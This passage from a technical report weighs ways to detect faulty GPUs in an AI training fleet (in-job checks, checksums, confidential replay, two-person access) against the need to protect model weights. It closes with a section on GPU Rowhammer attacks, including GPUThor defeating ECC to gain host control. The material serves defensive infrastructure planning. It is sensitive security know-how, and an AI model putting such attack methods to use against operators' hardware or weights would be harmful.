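| Faulty GPUs missed | 0 | Few | 23 to 25 |

The first two columns both show 33 by definition, because the rate counts only GPUs that checks within the job had found. ByteDance learned of one more faulty GPU by other means. Including it would raise the yearly total to about 35, so the checks might miss roughly two or three GPUs a year.

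All these figures are uncertain. The rate is based on only 13 cases, so the true number could easily be anywhere from 17 to 56 a year. It could be higher still because AEGIS checked only a sample of some calculations. But some of the 13 GPUs were probably defective before AEGIS started, so a fleet that has already removed its worst devices might have fewer new cases.

The estimate for the last policy also assumes that the operator tests every faulty GPU once. If the operator tested GPUs only after a visible failure, it would find far fewer. Only three of AEGIS's 18 incidents caused a visible failure, so the operator would test at most about eight of the 33 GPUs and identify about two of them as faulty.

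Testing more often might help. A 90-minute test of every GPU once a month would take 180,000 GPU-hours a year, or 0.2 percent of the fleet's time. If each test had an independent 25 percent chance of finding a fault, six monthly tests would find more than 80 percent of the faulty GPUs. But the chances are probably not independent, since a test that never uses the numbers that trigger a fault will miss it every time. Lei and colleagues warn that even bit-for-bit tests built to match the structure of the real job can't cover every input. Six monthly tests would therefore probably find between 25 and 80 percent of the faulty GPUs.

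Checks within the job take more computing. AEGIS slowed production training by 0.86 percent, equivalent to losing 86 of the 10,000 GPUs. With these checks, the operator would find perhaps 23 to 25 more faulty GPUs than with a single round of vendor tests. If faults appear evenly over the year and nobody finds those GPUs, they will do about 12 GPU-years of unreliable work by year's end.

The damage from silent data corruption varies. In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, most faulty nodes barely changed a model's accuracy, but one node ruined two models. An operator with one enormous training run has more reason to check for corruption than one with many small jobs that are easy to repeat.

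Open access adds much less, and it helps mainly with faults that nobody anticipated. Meta's engineers, for example, traced a faulty server by looking at the weights. After that incident, a lab could write a program that checks for extreme weights and reports only the server's name, but someone had to investigate the original case without one.

### How well the substitutes work

A lab can approve and sign a set of test programs in advance, so that its servers run only those programs. RAND similarly recommends that labs keep a read-only master copy of all software that affects the security of the weights and frequently compare the running software with it. Signing suits stress tests and vendor diagnostics, which rarely change. A signature proves only who approved a program, not that the program is harmless, so a test from an outside company should still run on a machine cleared of the weights.

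Engineers lose little by exporting checksums instead of whole tensors for comparison. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, saving every intermediate result made training more than 1,600 times slower, so a rule against exporting whole tensors mostly forbids something engineers could not do at scale anyway.

Checksums need a minimum block size. The XOR fingerprint of a single number is that number, so a tool that let users fingerprint very small blocks would reveal their contents. The fingerprint of a million numbers takes up no more space than one of those numbers, so it reveals little about them. It is safer still if the software compares the fingerprints and reports only which GPU's fingerprint differed.

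The report has to be precise enough to identify the device. If the 33 faulty GPUs were all in different places, the operator would have to set aside the following amounts of hardware over the year:

| What the check can identify | GPUs set aside | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty GPU | 33 | 0.3% |
| The server, with 8 GPUs | 264 | 2.6% |
| A group of 8 servers | 2,112 | 21% |

If the first check only narrows the fault to a group of machines, the operator needs a second, more detailed check to return the healthy ones to service. Zheng and colleagues suggest computing checksums inside the communication software as data passes between GPUs. They have not built this, but they expect it to hide nearly all of the extra computation, which would make constant checking practical.

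Replay inside a protected virtual machine uses the real weights and inputs without letting anyone see them. The key service releases the weights only to approved replay software, and the only output is whether the results matched. This works best when the original job also ran in confidential mode. Otherwise, the operator has to reset the GPU to switch modes, and data then moves through the machine differently. Either change could hide an intermittent fault. Confidential mode also slows transfers between servers, so repeating one operation on one server is more practical than replaying a step across hundreds of them.

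Some cases will still need a person. The lab could model these sessions on RAND's rules for sensitive work, so that two people approve each session, the access expires, and the system records what happens and limits the output. Even if every faulty GPU in the example required a session, the lab would approve only one every 11 days. Ordinary failures are far more common. At Meta's two published rates, a fleet of this size would have three to five interruptions a day, but logs and automatic tests can deal with most of them.

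RAND acknowledges that security reviews may cause significant delays. The delay matters less if the operator removes suspect machines immediately and diagnoses them later, as Zheng and colleagues advise, because a few idle servers waste far less than a stopped job. Temporary access is therefore a reasonable last resort for training. It would be harder to use during an outage of a service that people depend on, when every machine may be affected, leaving no healthy ones to switch to.

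### Error counts as a sign of an attack

Rowhammer attacks give the security team its own reason to want memory-error counts. In these attacks, a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, showed that this works on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card. They reduced a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent by flipping a single bit. ECC could prevent this, but it would make models run up to 10 percent slower on that card.

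In August 2026, the same researchers and a fourth colleague published GPUThor, a stronger version of their earlier attack. It is the first Rowhammer attack to defeat ECC on Nvidia GPUs, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. On four models of workstation card, it let an ordinary program take full control of the host with ECC switched on. Someone with that control could normally read any weights on an unprotected machine.

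The GPUThor attack can leave traces. OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, a summary of a press report, says the attack caused GPU resets and eventually led the hardware to mark itself for replacement. Nvidia's advice includes monitoring error readings and restricting untrusted programs.

A technician who mistook an attack for a failing card might return the card to Nvidia and leave the attacker's program running on another. To tell an attack from a hardware fault, the operator can check whether the errors stay with the GPU or follow a program to other GPUs. This check requires error counts and job records, neither of which contains weights. A sudden burst of errors does not prove an attack. On the Polaris supercomputer, 98 percent of the double-bit errors occurred on one day, and the researchers who studied them did not blame an attacker.

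The risk to large training fleets is less clear. The cards in the GPUThor tests use GDDR6 memory, while GPUs such as the H100 use HBM. The attacker also has to run a program on the GPU, which is easier in a cloud that rents GPUs to strangers than in a lab that runs only its own software. Even so, a lab that hid error counts to protect its weights would lose a possible warning of an attack on those weights.
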